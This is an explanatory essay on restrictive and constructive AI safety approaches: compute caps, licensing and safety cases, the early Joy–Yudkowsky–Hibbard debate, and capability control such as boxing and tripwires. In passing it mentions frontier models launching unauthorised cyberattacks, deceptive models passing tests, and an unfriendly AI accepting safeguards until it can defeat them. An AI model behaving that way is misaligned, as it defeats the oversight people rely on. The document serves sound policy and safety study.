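# Restrictive and constructive approaches to AI development, and how to judge AI projects by them

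## What restrictive and constructive approaches are

Restrictive and constructive approaches are two ways of trying to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. A restrictive approach stops or slows some AI development, or requires permission for it. One example is a law against training models above a certain size. A constructive approach produces a safer AI system, a method for making systems safer, or a defence against the harm that AI can do. Research into how large models work inside is constructive. Many large proposals combine the two approaches, which is part of why people who argue about them misunderstand one another.

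### The setting

An AI project is any organised effort to build or study AI systems, from a single research paper to a whole company. The dispute centres on projects that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that solve multi-step problems on their own and have also carried out cyberattacks nobody authorised. Some of the companies behind these models hope to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If a superintelligent system pursued something else, people might be unable to correct it.

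AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability serves both good and bad ends. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers fix them and intruders exploit them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) compares AI in this respect to the human mind. Amodei has a stake in the matter because he runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models. He concludes that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

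Developers make these choices in a race. Each company and country fears that a rival will get ahead, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to go slower. The *AGI* in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper warns that the faster systems improve, the less time researchers have to study them at one level of ability before they reach the next.

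### The definitions, and what they apply to

A restrictive measure is a rule or decision that directly prevents or delays some AI work, or requires permission for it. A constructive measure is an effort that directly creates a safer system, a safety method or a defence, or brings one about sooner.

The word "direct" matters because almost every measure also has indirect effects of the opposite kind. A ban on one sort of system may push engineers towards a safer design. A new safety method may reassure a company enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Classifying measures by their indirect effects would require forecasting those effects, and people disagree about the forecasts.

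"Restrictive" and "constructive" describe approaches here without judging them, although in everyday speech the first sounds critical and the second approving. A restrictive measure can be wise, and a constructive one can do damage. Neither word is a settled technical term, and writers on the subject mostly use their own terms. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about relinquishing dangerous technologies, and in 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about selectively supporting the technologies he preferred. More recently, Joe Carlsmith used "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* to mean deliberately slowing or stopping AI development.

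People also apply the contrast to different objects, sometimes to the AI system itself. Engineers can put limits around a system that could do harm, or they can try to make a system whose own behaviour is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes roughly this distinction between two kinds of argument. A "control argument" relies on controls that keep a system from exceeding its authorised capabilities, and an "intrinsic argument" relies on the model's internal behaviour. The definition of a restrictive measure has to be broadened slightly to cover such controls, because the work left undone is the system's own.

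Other debates are about the developer. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or above may do business. Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. No company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. The framework includes tests for high-risk systems, but much of it would apply to a company regardless of what its models could do. The constructive approach is to found or fund a better developer. Amodei says Anthropic's purpose is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals compete on safety.

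At the broadest level, these approaches apply to the order in which a society gets its technologies. A government might hold back models that can break into computer networks while it pays for tools that repair those networks. This follows the idea of differential technological development, which deliberately combines a restrictive approach, delaying harmful technologies, with a constructive one, speeding up protective technologies.

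An argument about one object often fails when applied to another. For example, if no outside limits could contain a superintelligent system, that would be a serious objection to relying on such limits, but not to licensing the companies that might build the system.

### Contrasts that are easy to confuse with this one

Both restrictive and constructive measures can be either voluntary or required by law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data.) This delay was a restrictive measure that the company adopted voluntarily.

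The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, has both constructive and restrictive parts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems if those systems cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. This duty is constructive because its direct effect is to ensure that a safety mechanism exists. The bill's restrictive part would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance.

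"Restrictive" also doesn't simply mean slow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several proposals by how a laboratory would divide its computing power among serving customers (*i*), research to make models more capable (*x*) and safety research (*s*). For a laboratory at full speed, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts *x* at 50 percent and *s* at 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers if nothing else uses computing power. The table below uses those figures. The 15 percent floor in its last row is arbitrary and only shows the mechanism.

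| Regime | Customers (*i*) | Capability research (*x*) | Safety research (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Pause, all computing to customers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pause with safety research | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Safety floor of 15% | 35% | 50% | 15% |

The pause in the second row is purely restrictive, since it halts safety research too. The pause in the third row restricts capability research just as strictly but multiplies the computing power for safety research by eleven. The safety floor is a constructive rule that leaves capability research its full share, but customers get less service. A constructive measure can therefore reduce present benefits without slowing capability research.

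Going slower does not always make AI development safer. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to the dangers of that level, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Some people expect restrictions to speed up development in the end. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in support of the Kill Switch Act, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicts that developers who can shut their systems down will win trust and ship sooner. Beall is an advocate, and he supports this prediction with an analogy but no data.

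Whether an approach is restrictive or constructive is also separate from whether its supporters are for or against AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) calls for a pause on frontier experiments, for licensing, and for a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence. The institute also funds technical safety research and wants more AI for medicine, teaching and clean energy, because it believes most of what people want from AI does not require superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also asks the industry to slow down. Someone who wished that nobody had invented AI could, without contradiction, spend a career building defences against it.

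### Four test cases

**A legal cap on training compute** makes it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of calculation. Its direct effect is to prevent those training runs, so it is entirely restrictive.

Real bills mostly use such a line for something milder than a cap. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that under the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, a developer could still train a model with more than 10^26 operations but would have to give the government transparency and incident reports. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to a cap. It would let a federal testing body require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on inputs to development such as compute, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

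A cap on training would not limit inference, which is the running of a finished model. This gap may be large. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone.

**A grant for interpretability research** is constructive because it forbids nothing and, if the research succeeds, makes a safety method arrive sooner. Interpretability researchers observe a model's intermediate calculations to understand how it turns an input into an output. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains why this might reduce harm. Tests of behaviour show only what a model did in the tests, and a deceptive model could pass them. Someone who knew the procedure the model follows could better predict what it will do elsewhere, and could steer it.

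Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research by its aim, so a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Classifying projects by their direct effect is more demanding. By that standard, a grant intended to be constructive does not count as constructive if it yields no method and only helps a company build stronger models.

A regulator could require a safety case before it licenses a company to train or release a model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case for AI as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The MONITOR Act, also before Congress, would require approval before release. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards.

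Such a licence is restrictive because the developer needs permission. It is also constructive because the developer must produce an argument backed by evidence, and often must first build the safeguards that the argument describes. Clymer and colleagues list four kinds of argument, and how much the developer has to build depends on which it chooses. It can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, which it can sometimes achieve by keeping the system weak. To argue that its control measures are strong enough, it needs working controls, and to argue that a capable system is trustworthy, it needs good evidence of alignment. The fourth kind, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. The same licence may therefore do little more than cap what one applicant builds, while requiring something close to a research programme from another.

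The safety case makes this licence both restrictive and constructive. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires licences for supplying large amounts of remote computing power to customers tied to China and certain other countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing power the customer can reach. Making a model safer does not exempt a supplier, so the Commerce Department's licence is only restrictive.

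Developers often train a model on human preferences, which can teach it to refuse dangerous requests. People compare the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This works partly because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, judging an answer to a complex task is easier than writing one. If people prefer a refusal when the model is asked for a nerve agent recipe, the model learns to refuse.

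Whether trained refusal counts as restrictive or constructive depends on whether we consider the developer or the system. It is constructive towards the developer, because it produces a safer system without making anyone stop or wait. But it also restricts the system, since the model doesn't do something it could do. Where knowledge is dual-use, a toxicologist with an honest purpose may get the same refusal as a poisoner. The licence is mixed for a different reason, because it is both restrictive and constructive towards the developer.

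Refusal is also weaker protection than it can appear. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction* lists it among the intrinsic limits on risk. It gives an example in which the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies it, rests on the observation that training enforces refusal "across tested scenarios". That observation does not establish the claim, because tests cover only the prompts that the testers thought of, and someone with a copy of the model may be able to train the refusals out.

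To decide which measures to support, one has to know whether restriction delays the benefits of AI, and by how much. Classifying the measures doesn't answer this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei relates the question to the death of his father, who had a disease that became curable a few years later. A donor awarding a grant or an engineer choosing an employer also needs to know how to recognise a good AI project. The label "constructive" isn't enough, because any company can say that it is building something safer.

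## The first debate over regulation, relinquishment and support

Between 2000 and 2003, three people set out the main positions on whether to stop, regulate or build advanced AI. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for stopping. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit, replied that nobody could stop AI and that people should help build a safe AI first. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI. Yudkowsky now calls for a worldwide halt, so it is worth checking which of his original premises failed.

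### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. He feared them mainly because their products might copy themselves. A single self-copying robot or microbe can quickly become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

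Joy also expected the new technologies to be far easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and closely guarded information. He believed that the new technologies would need no rare materials or large facilities, and wrote that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." If so, a small group could cause destruction on a scale that once required a state.

Joy considered defensive technology and rejected it. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere to fight off dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself. He thought developing shields against any of these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That left relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds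 of knowledge.

Joy argued that relinquishment can work, noting that the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

This example is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years. Biological weapons also have no commercial market, while Joy admitted that companies would widely pursue the three technologies he warned about. He concluded that enforcement would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also thought scientists would have to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath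 and report violations even if the personal consequences were severe.

Joy was alarmed because he thought knowledge alone would be enough to build dangerous new technologies, without large and conspicuous equipment. If he was right, his remedy, relinquishment, would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have little to look for.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Other futurists soon objected. Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic". Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gave a much more detailed reply. Most of this long document is about how to design a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people and does not harm them. Its policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign.

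Yudkowsky started by comparing existential risks, which are risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Suppose people can either accept a 20 percent existential risk or try to escape all risk, with a 5 percent chance of success and a 90 percent risk if they fail. Trying to escape carries a total risk of 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, which is more than four times the risk of accepting, though it may feel better because it offers some hope of complete safety. In general, an attempt at prevention that succeeds with probability *p* and leaves a risk *r* when it fails is worth making only if (1 − *p*) × *r* is lower than the risk of not trying.

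Yudkowsky believed that trying to relinquish AI would fail this test, partly because AI was not the only danger. A Friendly AI could help people handle nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to protect them from AI. He therefore wanted AI to come first and saw any delay in AI relative to nanotechnology as a drawback.

Yudkowsky also denied that anyone could carry out a worldwide ban. Joy had written that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity lacks the unity that word implies. He argued that if people could agree never to build AI, they could more easily agree to end world hunger. In his view, a ban on human cloning can succeed by keeping cloning rare, but a ban on AI fails as soon as one group builds it. The most he could imagine was a ban in the United States and most other nations.

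Such a ban would barely slow the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky argued that the more computing power researchers have, the less clever they need to be to create AI. After a ban, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Faster computers would not make it easier to make an AI friendly, because that depends on understanding. On this view, delay helps only careless builders. A ban would also leave the lead to people who care less about safety.

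Yudkowsky expected that, without a ban, the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of friendliness. A review board could improve on this only if at least one leading project were less competent than the board. Even then, the board would also impose its ideas on every project more competent than itself.

He thought these researchers would lose little time by being careful. He predicted that even a very rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careless rival would therefore gain only a small advantage, probably less than it would gain from more money or better staff.

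Yudkowsky objected to regulation because he thought legislators would choose the wrong rules. Most proposals he had heard were for some unbreakable restraint, like the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought these proposals appealed to people who imagined AI as a human-like enemy. Good design would be much harder to put into law. He compared legislating it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code divided into well-separated parts. A programmer who does not understand modularity can still write code that looks modular. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and with which a court could verify compliance.

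Selective support avoids these difficulties because it does not need a majority. Regulation and relinquishment achieve nothing until their supporters have enough political power, but each additional supporter of a good project helps it a little. The Singularity Institute followed this strategy by starting its own AI project and by trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas, including a list of recommended design features. This meant speeding up both AI development and research on making AI safe.

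Yudkowsky attached conditions to some of these claims. He thought safety would take little extra effort only while there was enough computing power for AI but not far more than enough. With far more, a project could produce AI by directed evolution, a process that varies programs and keeps the ones that perform best. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped this work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive such a race with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. He also allowed that money might matter more than the researchers' intelligence, in which case safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory of friendliness.

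### Hibbard's case for regulation

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute), Hibbard (2003) argued that Yudkowsky focused on researchers when he should have focused on the wealthy organisations that would own the $5 billion computers running the most powerful AI. Researchers might have the ideas, but these organisations would choose the AI's values. Companies would want profit, and governments would want military and political power. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make them protect everyone's interests, as it had with cars and household chemicals.

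Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that the main danger was accident. A company that wanted an AI to serve its profits would have to know how to give an AI any values at all. He did not believe that such a company would know how, so its AI would do something nobody intended. People who fought over the AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He added that very large computers were dangerous because people might use them to "brute-force" AI without understanding it. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write them themselves.

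The two men also disagreed about how quickly AI would advance. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that rapidly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and that point, which would give the public time to react.

Later that month, Hibbard set out three possible policies:

- Governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted. Hibbard thought this technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the wealth that AI creates.
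- Governments could leave AI unregulated. He thought that the public would not accept this, and that it would almost certainly produce unsafe AI.
- Governments could allow AI but regulate it. He chose this as the best of a set of bad alternatives.

Hibbard did not want regulation immediately, because he thought it would do harm while researchers were still far from real intelligence. One objection was that rules would hold back only the projects that obeyed them. He replied that an illegal project would have to hide its computers and designers, while projects that cooperated would have the resources of major companies and governments.

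Yudkowsky responded with a challenge that he said no supporter of regulation had yet met. He asked Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard replied on 29 May 2003 with a draft that he said professionals would have to refine.

His rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations per second, and he guessed that *N* might be 10^15. Such a machine could have only one initial goal, human happiness. A second program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Ordinary learning programs that needed more computing power could apply for exemptions.

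Hibbard described a strict version of enforcement, in which only a government project could build such machines, and a milder one that also licensed private projects. Inspectors would work inside the licensed design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design obeyed the rule. Because few factories make chips, governments could require every powerful chip to include a control that would shut it down if it were part of a large uncertified cluster. Treaties would extend the system to other countries, with an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

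Hibbard's rule supports Yudkowsky's prediction about bad regulations, because it would require every developer to make the same mistake in choosing a machine's goal. A machine that pursues whatever a program registers as happiness could achieve that goal by producing smiles, whether or not the people were happy. A powerful enough machine might even produce, without any people, the signals that the program registers.

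His ideas about enforcement have held up better, but his numerical limit is outdated. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in AI training, so Hibbard's limit would now apply to a computer with a single such chip. Legislators who write a numerical limit into law therefore have to provide for changing it. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations measures the total calculation used in training rather than the speed of the machine. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take about 3,000 years to reach it.

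### Later arguments against a ban

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, agreed with Yudkowsky about bans but wanted the government to do more. He thought a treaty against AI would be harder to verify than one against nuclear weapons, because a bomb requires substantial infrastructure, while colleges do AI research and, he believed, someone could do it in a garage. He also argued that if the United States gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to develop it.

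McGinnis doubted that Joy's oath would work either. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would stop others from keeping it because advances in computing matter to national defence. Private industry would offer large rewards for breaking it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not easily predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

He proposed that the government fund friendly AI the way the US National Institutes of Health funds medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. He preferred grants to rules because the government did not know enough to write clear requirements. He also preferred them to prizes because nobody could define what a winner would have to achieve.

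The panels would have some of the same trouble as a regulator in recognising good work, but wasting a grant on one project would do less harm than imposing a bad rule on every project. The weakness of McGinnis's plan is its small size. He hoped that friendly AI would keep a head start in computing power and help people control other kinds of AI, but a modest grant programme could not give it that head start over companies that spend billions of dollars.

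Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fail whenever governments tried it. They considered bans before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is possible fairly soon. Goertzel and Pitt were building an open-source AGI system, so they had an interest in whether AGI was banned.

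Before the Sputnik moment, they argued, governments could not say what they were banning. AGI research shares many methods with ordinary software that nobody would give up, such as search engines and military planning tools. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI without reaching a definitive conclusion. After the Sputnik moment, AGI would look too valuable to ban. Negotiators would work slowly while the technology advanced quickly, and countries that cheated would be hard to catch because AI research has no equivalent of a nuclear test that foreign instruments can detect. A ban that some countries broke could be worse than no ban, since it would move the work to places with less concern for ethics.

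The one exception they allowed was that governments might have time to negotiate a treaty if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment. They also accepted that governments had slowed nuclear power, but noted that it is easy to define, belongs to one industry and carries immediate risks. They advised developing AGI sooner, together with a theory of its ethics, before computing became powerful enough for careless people to build it by brute force.

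### The premises in 2026

Later developments have most affected the claim about computing power. Yudkowsky was right that computing power would keep growing. He, McGinnis, and Goertzel and Pitt all expected this growth to let ever smaller groups build advanced AI, but frontier models have become more expensive to build. Leading developers now spend more than $100 million, the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, to train one.

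The supply of the necessary chips is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the most advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. A few governments could therefore restrict the growth of computing power for AI, which Yudkowsky considered about as realistic as ridding the world of nuclear weapons. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers have continued to release strong models, so these controls slow a determined country but do not stop it.

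Yudkowsky's point about falling requirements still holds for any fixed level of ability, because training methods improve and the computing power needed to match an older model falls each year. Anyone can also copy a finished model once its developer publishes it. Control over chips therefore delays access to a given level of ability, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the methods improve.

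This concentration also partly weakens Goertzel and Pitt's argument about definitions. A government does not have to distinguish AGI from ordinary software if it regulates only very large training runs, since few ordinary products need them. It could also look for large data centres, which are easier to find than a research project in a garage. A threshold based on size is still crude, because a developer might reach a dangerous ability with a smaller run, or by using more computing power on a finished model.

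The claim that no "we" exists has held up so far. No treaty limits frontier AI, although several people have drafted one. Anthropic's recent delay bound only Anthropic. But a halt would require agreement only among the countries that supply advanced chips and those that can build frontier models, a much smaller group than the united humanity Yudkowsky had in mind. Even that might be too hard, since the group includes the United States and China.

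The record gives less support to the idea that the most advanced projects are safe because they have the best researchers. The leading companies employ many of the best people in the field, yet frontier models have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised. Making models safe has turned out to require different skills from making them powerful. Money also matters a great deal, as Yudkowsky had allowed it might, because even a brilliant team cannot train a frontier model without a large data centre.

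No one can yet say whether safety takes a tenth as much work as the rest of AI, because no one has built a highly capable system and shown that it is reliably safe. The full-speed laboratory in *Agreements Have a Clock* gives capability research ten times as much computing power as safety research, but this ratio is an assumption about how laboratories allocate computing power, so it isn't evidence of how much work safety requires.

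Yudkowsky based his 2001 estimate on an AI whose programmers design its goals. Modern developers instead adjust billions of numbers automatically until the model performs well. This method shares the feature that worried him about directed evolution, since developers can produce abilities that they do not understand. By his own conditions, the estimate should not apply to such systems.

His objection to regulation has survived in a narrower form. Lawmakers still cannot write a law that guarantees a friendly AI, but regulators can verify a limit on computing power and enforce it without any theory of friendliness, because the limit is meant to prevent a system from existing. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules on how to make AI safe than against rules requiring developers to stop. A licence that depends on a safety case falls between the two, because the developer has to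 supply the theory but the regulator still has to recognise a bad one.

Yudkowsky was right that selective support works without a threshold of political power. A donor can fund interpretability research today without persuading any legislators. But he did not establish that many small contributions would be enough. They help only if safety research produces results before someone builds a dangerous system, and supporters of that research do not control how fast others develop AI.

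### Yudkowsky's turn to a halt

In March 2023, Business Insider reported that 1,125 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the pause would be better than nothing, but he had not signed because the letter asked for too little.

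In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the shutdown of the large chip clusters that developers use for them. He wanted governments to track sales of these chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over time as training methods became more efficient. He also wrote that allied nuclear countries should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and again called for an international halt.

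This is the kind of relinquishment Yudkowsky rejected in 2001, although it covers frontier AI and leaves most other technology alone. It also meets the challenge he gave Hibbard, since a ceiling on training is a specific rule that governments could try to enforce. Like Hibbard, he now relies on limiting computing power, controlling chips and reaching international agreement.

He once assumed that nobody could hold back computing power, but his plan now depends on holding it back. He also stopped trusting the leading projects. Slashdot quotes his statement in *Time* that progress in capabilities is running "vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment. If that is true, the most capable builders are not safe builders, and making AI safe is not a small addition to the rest of the work. Selective support would then be too slow to be the main policy. He no longer wants AI to arrive early as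 a protection against nanotechnology, because he now expects AI to kill everyone.

He still thinks that the main danger is accident, and that a careless company and a malicious one would both lose control of what they built. He also still thinks that better methods and more computing power make dangerous AI easier to build, which is why his ceiling has to fall. He still doubts that governments will cooperate. In *Time* he described the adoption of his policy as a miracle, but he no longer sees that as a reason not to ask for it.

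Yudkowsky could change his conclusion while still comparing risks the way he did in 2001. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence carries a 95 percent risk of extinction whether careful or careless people do it. An attempted halt with a 5 percent chance of success lowers the total risk to about 90 percent (0.95 × 0.95), even if failure leaves the careless in the lead. Someone who believes that careful builders would bring the risk down to 20 percent, and that a failed ban would raise it to 90 percent, should still prefer what Yudkowsky recommended in 2001.

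## Constraining a system or designing it to be safe

The first debate was mostly about what governments and developers should do. For a single AI system, the choice is between outside limits, such as a sealed network or an off switch, and safety by design, which means making the system safe through its goals, training or architecture.

### Four versions of the distinction

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky criticised what he called the "adversarial attitude", in which people treat an AI like a person they expect to betray them. They add many safeguards against things the AI would try only after it had already gone wrong. He thought this was the wrong thing to focus on because, as he wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

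He blamed this attitude partly on old stories in which a resentful djinn twists the wording of a wish, or a golem obeys the literal words because it does not understand what its maker meant. Readers of such stories try to protect themselves by wording commands more carefully. Yudkowsky replied that someone who decides to cross the street never worries about taking "cross" to mean "pave over", because the mind that forms the wish also interprets it. He wanted programmers to aim for "unity of will" by giving the AI whatever produces good wishes in people, so that it would form such wishes itself. The AI would be modelled on an idealised altruistic person so that it did not inherit its programmers' mistakes.

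Yudkowsky accepted some safeguards. Radiation might flip a bit in the AI's memory, or a programmer might make an error, and either could produce an AI that the original would consider unfriendly. A friendly AI should want protection against this and could help build it. Yudkowsky expected the AI to rewrite its own code, so he wanted features that it would restore if someone deleted them.

This reasoning works for an AI that is already friendly. If the programmers have failed to build one, they may not be able to tell, because an unfriendly AI also has a reason to accept safeguards until it can defeat them.

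The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the best-known version of the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called limiting what an AI can do "capability control" and shaping its goals "motivation selection". According to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, he wanted developers to put such methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have so great an advantage that nobody could constrain it.

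*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, covers the main forms of capability control:

- **Boxing** reduces the AI's contact with the outside world. The AI needs some contact to be useful, and small channels are hard to close.
- **Incentives** make it worthwhile for the AI to cooperate. For example, developers could make later rewards count for much less than immediate ones, so that a long plan to gain power would not be worth the early risk of detection.
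- **Stunting** keeps the AI weak or poorly informed. A strong AI may still infer a lot from a little information.
- **Tripwires** are tests that the AI does not know about. Developers shut it down if it crosses a boundary.

Motivation selection has its own difficulties, which the legal philosopher John Danaher described in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Developers could write rules into the AI, but a rule against letting people come to harm might lead it to put everyone in a coma. They could give it a procedure for working out what people would want after long reflection, but a small error in the procedure could be disastrous. They could also increase the intelligence of a person who has good motives, but this might magnify the person's flaws.

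Bostrom's remaining method, domesticity, gives an AI modest goals in a narrow setting. He thought it might be feasible to specify how an AI should behave in one situation, even if nobody could do so for every situation. The standard example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Danaher pointed out that even an oracle might try to acquire vast resources to make sure its answers were correct. Its idea of a small effect on the world would also have to match ours.

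*Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because both mainly provide more time. While one developer keeps its AI in a box, a less careful developer may build one without a box. The guide notes that this view may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might do work that helps people reach a more stable situation.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) surveyed the proposals and sorted them by where the restriction comes from. External constraints, such as a sealed environment, act on the AI from outside, while internal constraints are part of its design. They covered regulation and other measures by society separately.

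Sotala and Yampolskiy found broad agreement that external constraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a superintelligent one. They worried that a research team might run a simple confinement procedure and think it had been careful enough. Even so, they listed confinement and oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred systems that learn human values or have human-like minds.

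They also identified designs, which they called motivational weaknesses, that make an AI easier to control without improving its values. A developer might give an AI goals that are very easy to satisfy, so that it has little to gain from seizing more resources. Or it might make the AI indifferent to the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware. These designs are internal constraints meant to help external ones work.

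*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes containment from goal safety. Containment is any measure that stops an AI from gaining enough power to dominate the world. Goal safety means giving the AI goals that would keep it from causing a catastrophe even if it had that power.

They put both into a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In this one, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

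1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Someone builds an AI that can start this process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it.

Since the catastrophe requires all six, either successful containment or successful goal safety would prevent it. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought the numbers were too uncertain. They also did not know whether people could make an AI's goals safe entirely before it began to improve itself or would also have to intervene during the process, so they marked that part of the diagram "AND/OR?".

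### Why the same measure changes category

The table shows how these authors would classify five measures. It leaves out Yudkowsky, who cared less about the type of safeguard than about whether a friendly AI would agree to it.

| Measure | Bostrom | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Barrett and Baum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment | Capability control | External constraint | Containment |
| AI that only answers questions | Motivation selection | Internal constraint | Containment |
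| Later rewards count for much less | Capability control | Internal constraint | Not discussed |
| Enhancing human abilities | Motivation selection | Measure by society | Containment |
| AI that learns human values | Motivation selection | Internal constraint | Goal safety |

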